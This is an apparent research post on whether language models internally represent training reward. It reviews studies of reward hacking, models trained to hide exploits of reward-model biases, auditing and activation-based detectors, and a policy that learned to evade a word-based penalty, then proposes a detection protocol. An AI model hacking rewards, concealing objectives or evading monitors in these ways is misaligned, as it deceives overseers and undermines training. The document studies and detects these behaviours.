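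Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both an action and the view that it is wrong. Weak steering with a feature activates the idea of the action, while strong steering also triggers guilt or refusal. A reward hacking feature might work the same way, in which case high activation could precede either a hack or a decision not to hack.

To see what post-training had changed, Anthropic took transcripts in which the post-trained model misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the pretrained and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness increased most, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common. Part of the increase may come from choosing transcripts in which a post-trained model had already misbehaved, but that selection doesn't explain why some kinds of misbehaviour rose and others fell.

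If reward had strengthened one general variable, Anthropic's analysis of post-training would have been a good place to find it. However, Anthropic had difficulty tracing the changes to particular features. The causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, but those effects did not clearly correlate with how much the features' activity had shifted. In some cases, a simple text search found training data that had directly reinforced similar behaviour. That looks more like the local habits Turner expected than a general drive for reward. The evidence is weak because the sparse autoencoder covered one layer of one snapshot and could have missed a general variable.

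### A model with a known objective

Nobody knows for certain what Mythos Preview was aiming at in these episodes, so the labels can't be checked against its actual aim. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this problem by teaching a model about flaws in the reward models used for training, then training it to exploit some of them. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three discovered its objective. Their methods included SAEs, prompts designed to elicit revealing answers, and searches of the training data.

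This case is about as favourable to SAEs as possible, because the reward-related objective was known and had been deliberately trained into the model. But the teams combined several methods, so their success can't be credited to SAEs alone.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools separately. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained them all not to confess. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to generate many openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

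The researchers found that a tool could surface useful evidence and still not help, because the agent ignored the evidence, couldn't separate it from noise or didn't form a hypothesis from it. Another possible problem is that the SAEs lacked features for what the later training added, because Goodfire, an interpretability company, had made them for the ordinary Llama model.

One version of Llama 3.3 70B was trained to exploit reward-model biases and never admit it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the biases are fictional, so outsiders can't recognise the exploits from the output alone. An independent analysis posted on a forum compared 3,573 pairs of responses, each with one response that concealed the behaviour and one that confessed it, and found 43 SAE features consistently more active on the concealing response. It then followed four of these features through three stages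 of training.

Two of these features seemed to represent deflecting a question. The difference in their activity between concealing and confessing responses was close to zero after the model had read documents about the biases, and it stayed there after DPO had trained the model to exploit them. The differences rose to 0.040 and 0.012 only after adversarial training, which taught the model to withstand questioning. The texts were the same at every stage, so changes in the model's writing don't explain the rise.

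The features therefore tracked training to hide the exploitation rather than the exploitation itself. An auditor who used them to detect reward hacking would have missed the model at the stage when it hacked openly. The evidence is limited because the analysis followed only four features, chosen because they separated the responses. It also averaged each response's activations before applying the SAE, which normally works on one token at a time.

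A second experiment tested whether the model favoured reward models over other readers. Each prompt attributed a new preference, such as for bullet points or historical figures, to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. Across 2,250 answers, the model followed the preference 80.0% of the time for both reward models and peer reviewers, and 78.4% of the time for general readers.

This null result is weak evidence about how the model represents reward. The automatic check counted any answer with more than three line breaks as using bullet points, and any answer containing "18" as mentioning a historical figure. A bread recipe could easily pass both without the model adjusting anything, and the experiment had no condition without a stated preference to show how often this happened. The preferences also never conflicted, whereas Højmark and colleagues set the grader against another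 authority to see which the model would follow.

### Detecting hacks from activations

Monitoring for known hacks is easier, since researchers can label examples and train a classifier. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a linear classifier on SAE features of activations from the last four layers to tell which copy had produced them.

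They then tested the classifier on copies trained on data containing 5% to 90% hacking examples. They compared its labels with GPT-4o's using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks the classifier flags. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

F1 depends heavily on how common hacks are. If three-quarters of the answers were hacks, a classifier that flagged everything would score 0.86. The training labels are a bigger problem. They recorded which copy wrote an answer, not whether the answer was a hack, so the classifier could do well by recognising the style of the hacking data.

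*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the value axis, collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, some with tests that the model could edit, and labelled what the model did. GPT-5.4 judged most of the attempts. The classifiers used raw activations rather than SAE features. The main measure was how often a classifier scored a hack above an honest attempt at the same problem, so a classifier couldn't succeed by learning which problems were easy to hack.

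| Evidence available to the detector | AUC on new problems |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.987 |
| 22 simple features of the code and tests | 0.985 |
| Both | 0.997 |

The second row uses no activations, so most of what the classifier detected was visible in the finished files, although activations did better when the model couldn't edit the tests. The model also had permission to cheat. It was told to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and when it couldn't edit the tests, it was explicitly told that printing the expected outputs would count as success. An activation that predicts a hack here could just reflect a plan to follow those instructions.

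The researchers also compared two definitions of a hack. One covered every attempted shortcut, and the other covered only shortcuts that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Where the model could edit the tests, one activation classifier trained on successful hacks detected these hacks with an AUC of 0.987. Its AUC for all attempts was 0.30, which means it usually scored honest solutions higher than attempted hacks. A second classifier reached only 0.65 on attempts. The training set had few successful hacks of this kind, and 80% of those in the test set came from three problems. Even so, a signal that a hack will succeed can be quite different from a signal that something is a hack, and someone searching for training reward could easily confuse the two.

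The team then used the classifier's score as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The training reward was R − λψ, where R is 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and ψ is the classifier's score from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.5, a hack with a score of 1 still earned 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than the 0 for an honest failure, and hacks made up 81% of passing solutions, almost the same as without a penalty. With λ = 2, such a hack earned −1, and the share fell to 2–3%. The classifier kept working as the policy changed, whereas the policy learned to evade a penalty based on word frequencies.

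These tests used new problems but familiar kinds of hack. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested transfer between kinds. Its detector seems to read the reward model, not the policy. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 for transfer between flattery and padding answers, but only 0.55 to 0.62, not far above chance, when one of the two kinds was code gaming. *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines eleven public datasets, also warns that success on one dataset is limited evidence of success on an unseen source. Developers may find "reward hacking" a useful category even if networks don't represent it as a single concept.

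It isn't clear that SAE features help detect reward hacking. The scores from Wilhelm and colleagues can't be compared with HackTrace's, because the models, hacks and measures all differ. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview, staff at Goodfire discuss why SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers on raw activations when detecting things like hallucinations or harmful intent. A classifier trained on raw activations can still use information that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

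### What would a shared feature show?

Suppose a feature is active both when a prompt offers 3 points and when a policy writes code that is about to pass its tests. This would suggest that the model represents both situations with a shared concept, provided that the feature doesn't also respond to unscored good news or to the word "test". To learn whether the model uses the feature to choose, researchers would still have to remove it and see whether choices change, as Demircan and colleagues did with their temporal-difference features.

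In a reward model, a feature's direct effect on the score is easy to calculate. The score is r = w·h + b, and the SAE gives h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, so

r ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + b.

A feature with an activation of 3 and a w·d of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the score. *IR³* (2026) uses this sum to break down a reconstructed reward function. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) uses SAEs on reward models to find features that separate hacked reasoning steps from normal ones. A policy has no known w, so its "reward" features can't be checked this way.

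Failing to find a shared feature would prove little, because an SAE can miss a variable that the network represents. Suppose the network represents an offer of points as c + e₁ and promising code as c + e₂, where c is a common signal for expected reward, e₁ and e₂ mark the two settings, and all three are orthogonal unit vectors. A standard SAE is trained to reconstruct activations while keeping the total of its coefficients small. With separate features for c, e₁ and e₂, it needs two coefficients of 1 in each setting, for a total of 2. With one feature for c + e₁ and another for c + e₂, it needs a single coefficient of √2, or about 1.41, so training favors these combined features over a separate feature for c.

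Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. The SAE would therefore learn one feature for "points in a game" and another for "code that works", and neither would be active in both settings. The two feature directions would still share the common signal, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.5. Researchers should therefore compare the directions of separate features, with matched controls, as well as look for a single feature that responds to both settings. They should also remove related features together, because removing only one would leave the common signal intact in the other.

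A convincing label isn't evidence that training created a feature. SAEs can score well on common measures of interpretability even when the network's weights are random, because some of the structure they find comes from the text. To find features that reward strengthened, researchers therefore need to compare checkpoints, as they would with any other probe.

Some researchers are returning to individual neurons. SAEs became popular because many neurons seemed to respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. An SAE's learned dictionary might also leave something out, and working with neurons avoids this error because an MLP's output is a weighted sum of its neurons. Researchers still have to work out what each neuron represents,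 so a "reward" neuron would need the same causal tests as a "reward" feature.

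## What experiment would confirm the link or rule it out?

A direct test would measure how a single model represents both stated points and training reward, then check whether the effect of the points depends on the representation of reward. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The protocol proposed here combines methods that researchers have used separately and adds two models whose training determines in advance whether stated points and reward are linked.

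### The prompts

In the basic prompt, the model chooses between proofreading a recipe for 9 points and sorting a list of dates for 4, and has to name the task it will do. A matched prompt is identical except that proofreading earns 1 point. The points effect is the difference between the two prompts in how often the model picks proofreading. If it does so 65% of the time at 9 points and 35% at 1 point, the effect is 30 percentage points.

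Unlike the number game, the prompt doesn't tell the model to maximise points. The tasks swap places in half of the prompts, which avoids the confound with option numbers in Bianco and Shiller's experiment. Each scenario also varies in four other ways:

- whether a game, the user or the grader of a training run awards the points
- whether the highest or the lowest score wins
- whether the points go to the model or to another player
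- whether the user has asked for the task that earns fewer points

With two amounts, this gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 prompts per scenario, before swapping the task order. The model only has to name a task, so running hundreds of scenarios would take little compute.

Golf scoring, in which the lowest score wins, separates the size of a number from its desirability. Suppose that under ordinary scoring, raising the offer from 1 to 9 shifts an activation by a because the number is larger and by b because the offer is better, for a total shift of a + b. Under golf scoring, the larger number is a worse offer, so the total shift is a − b. Half the sum of the two shifts is a, and half their difference is b. The protocol uses b as the points direction and keeps a as a control. This assumes that the two signals add, which researchers can check by testing the directions on new amounts.

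Changing who gets the points tests whether the signal concerns the model's own score. A variable for the model's expected score should barely change when another player earns the points, while a signal for the best option in the game should change as much as it does when the model earns them. The prompt must not ask the model to help the other player, because a grader might reward the model for helping. A signal related to emotion may not distinguish between recipients. As Williams reports, Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the same emotion representations for the assistant, the user and characters in stories.

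Control prompts attach the same numbers to other quantities, such as the recipe's length in pages or the weight of the book it comes from. If a direction built from page counts predicts reward as well as the points direction does, the points direction has no special connection to reward.

### The models

The protocol requires a base model and several checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run, all with open weights. Olmo 3 is the easiest place to start because suitable checkpoints already exist. But given vigji's failed replication, not finding the link in Olmo 3 might be only weak evidence about models like o3, whose weights are closed.

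A new training run would give researchers more control. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) starts from Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B because they predate the routine use of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In a newer model, earlier training could already have created the link. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes runs of 500 steps with a checkpoint every 25 steps. The resulting 20 checkpoints should be enough to see whether a link grows gradually or appears suddenly.

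The checkpoints should also include one taken between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so that researchers can tell which stage caused a change. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen3-8B's rate of reward hacking on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, was 3% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

#### Two organisms with a known answer

The two model organisms start from the same model and train on the same kind of prompts. In the linked organism, the training reward equals the number of points stated in the prompt. In the unlinked organism, the reward depends on something else, such as whether the chosen task has a blue or a green label, and the stated points vary independently of the reward.

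The linked organism should be trained with the variant of GRPO in which the size of a reward affects the size of each update. Suppose two of four sampled answers pick a task worth 9 points and the other two pick one worth 1 point. The answers' weights in the update are then ±4. If the tasks were worth 2 points and 1 point, the weights would be only ±0.5.

Making the training reward equal the points stated in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the network represents both with a shared variable, because the model could get full reward by always picking the larger number. To prevent this, training should give the points only if the model completes the task, and the tasks should differ in difficulty. Suppose one problem is worth 9 points and the model solves it 20% of the time, while another is worth 3 points and the model solves it 90% of the time. The expected rewards are 1.8 and 2.7, so the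 problem with fewer points is the better choice. To choose well, the model has to combine the points with its chance of success.

Researchers could also use interchange intervention training to give a model an expected-reward variable at a known place, then test whether the method finds it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) discusses this technique, which trains a network to match a specified algorithm even when researchers swap parts of its activations.

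The unlinked organism might learn to ignore points, which would leave no points effect to study. Training it on some supervised examples of an assistant choosing the better offer would preserve the effect without rewarding it. A third copy should learn to imitate the linked organism's choices without any reward. This copy is needed because the effects of the maze training in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* largely persisted under supervised fine-tuning. If the imitating copy has just as strong a link, then learning to follow points is enough to create the link without reward.

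Neither organism has to hack its reward, which makes them easier to train. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on examples of exploits because no reinforcement learning run that was feasible to study produced high rates of hacking. An existing reward hacker would still be a useful extra case, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released the weights and training data of a model that exploits reward-model biases and hides that it does so. That model can't calibrate the method, because its training wasn't designed to tie stated points to reward. But testing it could show whether a different reward-related objective makes a model's response to points depend on expected reward.

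#### Why a null result needs the linked organism

If the method can't find the link in organisms whose training rewarded them with the stated points, failing to find one in another model is weak evidence against a link. Suppose the method detects the link in only 20% of linked organisms and gives a false alarm in 5% of unlinked ones. The chance of a null result is then 80% if the target model has a link and 95% if it doesn't, so a null result would lower a reader's estimate that the link exists from 50% to only 46%. If the method detected 90% of real links instead, the same result would lower that estimate to about 10%. Researchers would need several organisms of each kind, trained from different random seeds, to estimate these rates.

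### Finding the directions and testing transfer

At each layer, the researcher builds four directions. One is the points direction, b, which comes from comparing ordinary scoring with golf scoring. Another is the grader direction, which is the difference between prompts in which a training grader awards the points and prompts in which a game awards the same number. A third, the good-news direction, comes from comparing good and bad news that involves no score.

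To find the expected-reward direction, the researcher stops the model partway through its answers to programming problems, has it finish each answer 20 times from that point and averages the rewards. Within each problem, the researcher then subtracts the activations at stopping points with low average rewards from those at points with high ones. Some problems should have a faulty test that passes wrong answers, so that the direction doesn't just represent correctness.

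The transfer test checks whether the points direction correctly ranks two answers to the same problem by their reward, and whether the expected-reward direction correctly ranks offers of points. For comparison, the experiment runs the same tests on the good-news direction and the directions built from page numbers and weights.

### Removing a direction without overshooting

Researchers often ablate a component by setting it to zero, but zero may be far outside its normal range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how far an intervention goes. If a component has the value a in one prompt and a′ in its matched prompt, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2. When a researcher sets the component to v in the first prompt, the dose is

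λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its original value and its value in the matched prompt, and −1 sets it to the matched prompt's value.

Suppose the component along the expected-reward direction is 8 when the offer is 9 points and 4 when it is 1 point. Setting it to zero in the 9-point prompt lowers it by 8, twice as much as changing the offer to 1 point would. Doing this in both prompts makes the component lower than any real offer would. The model might then reject the task every time, and the points effect would disappear even if the direction normally contributed little to it. Setting the component to the midpoint, 6, in both prompts removes the difference between them along this direction and keeps the activation in its normal range.

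### The mediated share

The protocol's main measure is how much of the points effect disappears when a direction is removed:

mediated share = (effect before − effect after) / effect before.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, defines a component's indirect effect as the change in an output when a researcher replaces the component's normal value with another. The numerator applies this idea to the points effect.

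Ahmad and colleagues use the same ratio. In four open models, changing one or two neurons removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the models' combined preference for the right verdict on true and false statements. But they used a dose of −1, which replaces a neuron's signal with the opposite one. At that dose, neurons that carried the entire signal would reverse the verdict and have a share of 200%, so mediated shares can only be compared at the same dose.

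In epidemiology, the corresponding quantity is the proportion eliminated. *Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy* uses it to estimate how much of the effect of earlier drug use on treatment failure would disappear if doctors could deal with drug resistance. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that if the cause and the mediator interact, the remaining effect depends on the level at which the mediator is held. Points might, for instance, matter more to a model that expects to succeed, so researchers should hold the expected-reward component at several levels and report the proportion eliminated at each.

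The table gives an example with invented numbers. Effects are in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Effect before | Effect after | Mediated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Expected reward | 30 | 27 | 10% |
| Target model | Random | 30 | 28 | 7% |
| Linked organism | Expected reward | 30 | 9 | 70% |
| Linked organism | Random | 30 | 28 | 7% |

In the target model, removing the expected-reward direction lowers the effect by only 1 percentage point more than removing a random direction. In the linked organism, the difference is 19 percentage points. So the method can find a large link, and the target model doesn't seem to have one. Whether we can rule out a smaller link depends on how precise the measurements are.

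### How small is small enough?

A statistically non-significant difference doesn't show that there is no effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The researcher chooses a lower and an upper bound, then tests whether the true effect is below the first or above the second. If the data reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the effect is too small to matter. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between the bounds.

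Researchers can use the linked organism to help choose the bounds. Tomek and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a drug halves the force of a muscle and researchers want to know whether acidity is the cause. If it would take a change of about 0.3 pH units to produce that loss of force, they could set the bounds at ±0.1. In the invented example, a full link has an effect of 19 percentage points, so bounds of ±5 points would be reasonable. The researcher should fix the bounds before testing the target model.

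Suppose the extra loss in the target model averages 1 percentage point, with a standard deviation of 25 across scenarios. With 50 scenarios, the 90% interval runs from about −4.9 to 6.9. It contains zero but extends beyond 5, so the result is inconclusive. With 215 scenarios, it runs from about −1.8 to 3.8, which rules out a link of the chosen size. With 10,000, it runs from about 0.6 to 1.4, so the effect is real but negligible.

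The figure of 215 comes from a table in Lakens (2017), *Equivalence Tests*. A bound of 5 with a standard deviation of 25 is a standardised effect of 0.2. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that bound when the true effect is zero, a study with two separate groups needs 429 observations in each. A paired design needs half as many pairs, about 215. Here each pair is one scenario, measured with the expected-reward direction removed and with a random direction removed. Sampling the same scenario thousands of times wouldn't replace new scenarios, because it wouldn't show how much the effect varies from one scenario to another.

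### Swapping activations between matched prompts

Patching asks whether the representation of a better offer is enough to change the choice. The researcher runs the model on the 1-point prompt and replaces its activation with the one from the 9-point prompt, first in full and then only along the expected-reward direction. If h₁ and h₉ are the two activations and v is a direction of length 1, the partial patch is

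h₁ + [v·(h₉ − h₁)] v.

The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other, which is one reason to use single-digit offers.

The full patch is the reference for judging the partial one. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that patching a direction trained to change a model's output often changes it more than patching the whole activation does. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged movie reviews, and patching a single learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the whole review. The effects of an activation's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole activation shifts the output by 2 units and one direction shifts it by 6, the rest must shift it by about −4. Most of the excess disappeared when only the training objective was changed,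 so that the direction was trained to match the real effect of switching reviews.

The directions in this protocol come from averages and were not trained to change the choice, so they are less prone to this problem, but they can still mislead in another way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) shows that a direction can combine a part that varies between prompts but has no effect on later layers with a dormant part that could have an effect but normally doesn't vary. Patching along the combined direction activates the dormant part and changes the output, even though the network doesn't normally use it. In an MLP, researchers can check for this by removing the part of the direction that the output weights map to zero. The effect should survive only if it is real.

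The patching result doesn't have to match the mediated share, because patching moves the component to its value under another offer, while ablation holds it fixed. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* makes a similar point about medicine, that blocking a mediator may not prevent half of the cases even if half of the effect naturally passes through it.

### Objections

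*The model may not believe the prompt.* Højmark and colleagues distrust prompt-based tests of reward-seeking for this reason. A target model could have the link but not show it because it doesn't believe the offer. The linked organism can't reveal this problem, because it learned during training that stated points are real. Researchers could repeat the test on two copies of the target, one fine-tuned on documents saying that stated points count towards training reward and the other on documents saying that they never do. If the link appears only in the first copy, disbelief probably hid it in the original, although the documents might also have created it.

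*Ablation may damage the model.* After the ablation, the model should still be able to say which task earns more points, and the user's request should still affect its choices. Suppose a user's request for a task normally raises the model's rate of picking it by 40 percentage points. If removing the expected-reward direction cuts the effect of points from 30 percentage points to 9 but the effect of the request only from 40 to 39, the change is specific to points. If the effect of the request falls to 12, the model's choices have probably become less sensitive to everything in the prompt.

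*The link may not lie along one direction.* Geiger and colleagues show how testing the wrong direction can give a false negative. Their toy network checks whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its two neurons are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), the sum is 0.60 and the output is "no". Copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) raises the sum to only 1.54, and the output stays "no", so h₁ doesn't seem to carry x₁. But if the researcher rotates the two neurons by 20 degrees, one coordinate becomes exactly x₁. Copying that coordinate raises the sum to 1.88, and the output changes to "yes".

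Their method, distributed alignment search, learns such a rotation and can find a variable spread over several dimensions. The protocol could use it if ablating single directions finds nothing. But too flexible a search will find a link in any network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, even language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for a grammatical task.

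Researchers can use the organisms to set a practical limit on this flexibility, starting with one dimension and adding more as long as the search finds the link in linked organisms but not in unlinked ones or in networks with random weights. It is also sensible to start with linear searches because *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. However, Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

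Backup pathways may hide the link. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an attention head contributes 0.5 to an answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because other components make up the remaining 0.3.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components don't switch on in response to damage. They tested 81 downstream components, and 68 changed in proportion to the dose. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights, which already opposed the main signal in the intact model and opposed it less as that signal weakened.

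Suppose the expected-reward direction adds 20 percentage points to the points effect, a counterweight subtracts 8, and other routes add 18, for a total of 30. Setting the expected-reward component to its midpoint removes both the 20 and the counterweight's −8, so the effect falls to 18 and the mediated share is 40%. If the researcher also holds the counterweight at its original value, the effect falls to 10 and the share is 67%. The 40% reflects the net effect of the expected-reward signal, and the 67% reflects its effect before the counterweight offsets it. The researcher should report both, because strong counterweights could make a real link look negligible in the net figure.

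With these checks, a null result would be good evidence against a link of a given size if:

- the method finds the link in most linked organisms and rarely in unlinked ones
- the target model's choices clearly depend on points, since otherwise the mediated share divides by a number close to zero
- the 90% interval for the loss specific to expected reward lies within the bounds
- the result holds in the copy that believes the points are real, and when the researcher holds likely counterweights fixed

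### From results to hypotheses

If the organisms show that the method works, the table gives the best explanation for each pattern of results. Real results may be mixed, because different parts of a network could fit different hypotheses.

| Transfer | What reduces the points effect when removed | Other evidence | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None between offers of points and answers about to earn reward | The points direction, but not the expected-reward direction | The effect is similar for a made-up unit | Task quantity |
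| Works in both directions, and for good news without a score | The expected-reward and good-news directions, by similar amounts | The base model already shows the overlap | Going well |
| Works between offers and notices of grading, but doesn't rank answers by reward | The grader direction, if anything | The shared signal is as strong for penalties as for bonuses | Grading |
| Works in both directions, but not for good news without a score | The expected-reward direction, much more than the good-news direction | The signal is weaker when another player gets the points, and the mediated share grows during reinforcement learning | Reward variable |
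| Works in both directions, but not for good news without a score | The expected-reward direction, much more than the good-news direction | The mediated share is the same before and after reinforcement learning | A scoring variable from pretraining |
| Works in both directions | Not the expected-reward direction, with a loss inside the equivalence bounds | The conditions for a meaningful null result hold | Shared information that has little effect on these choices, which counts against a reward variable |
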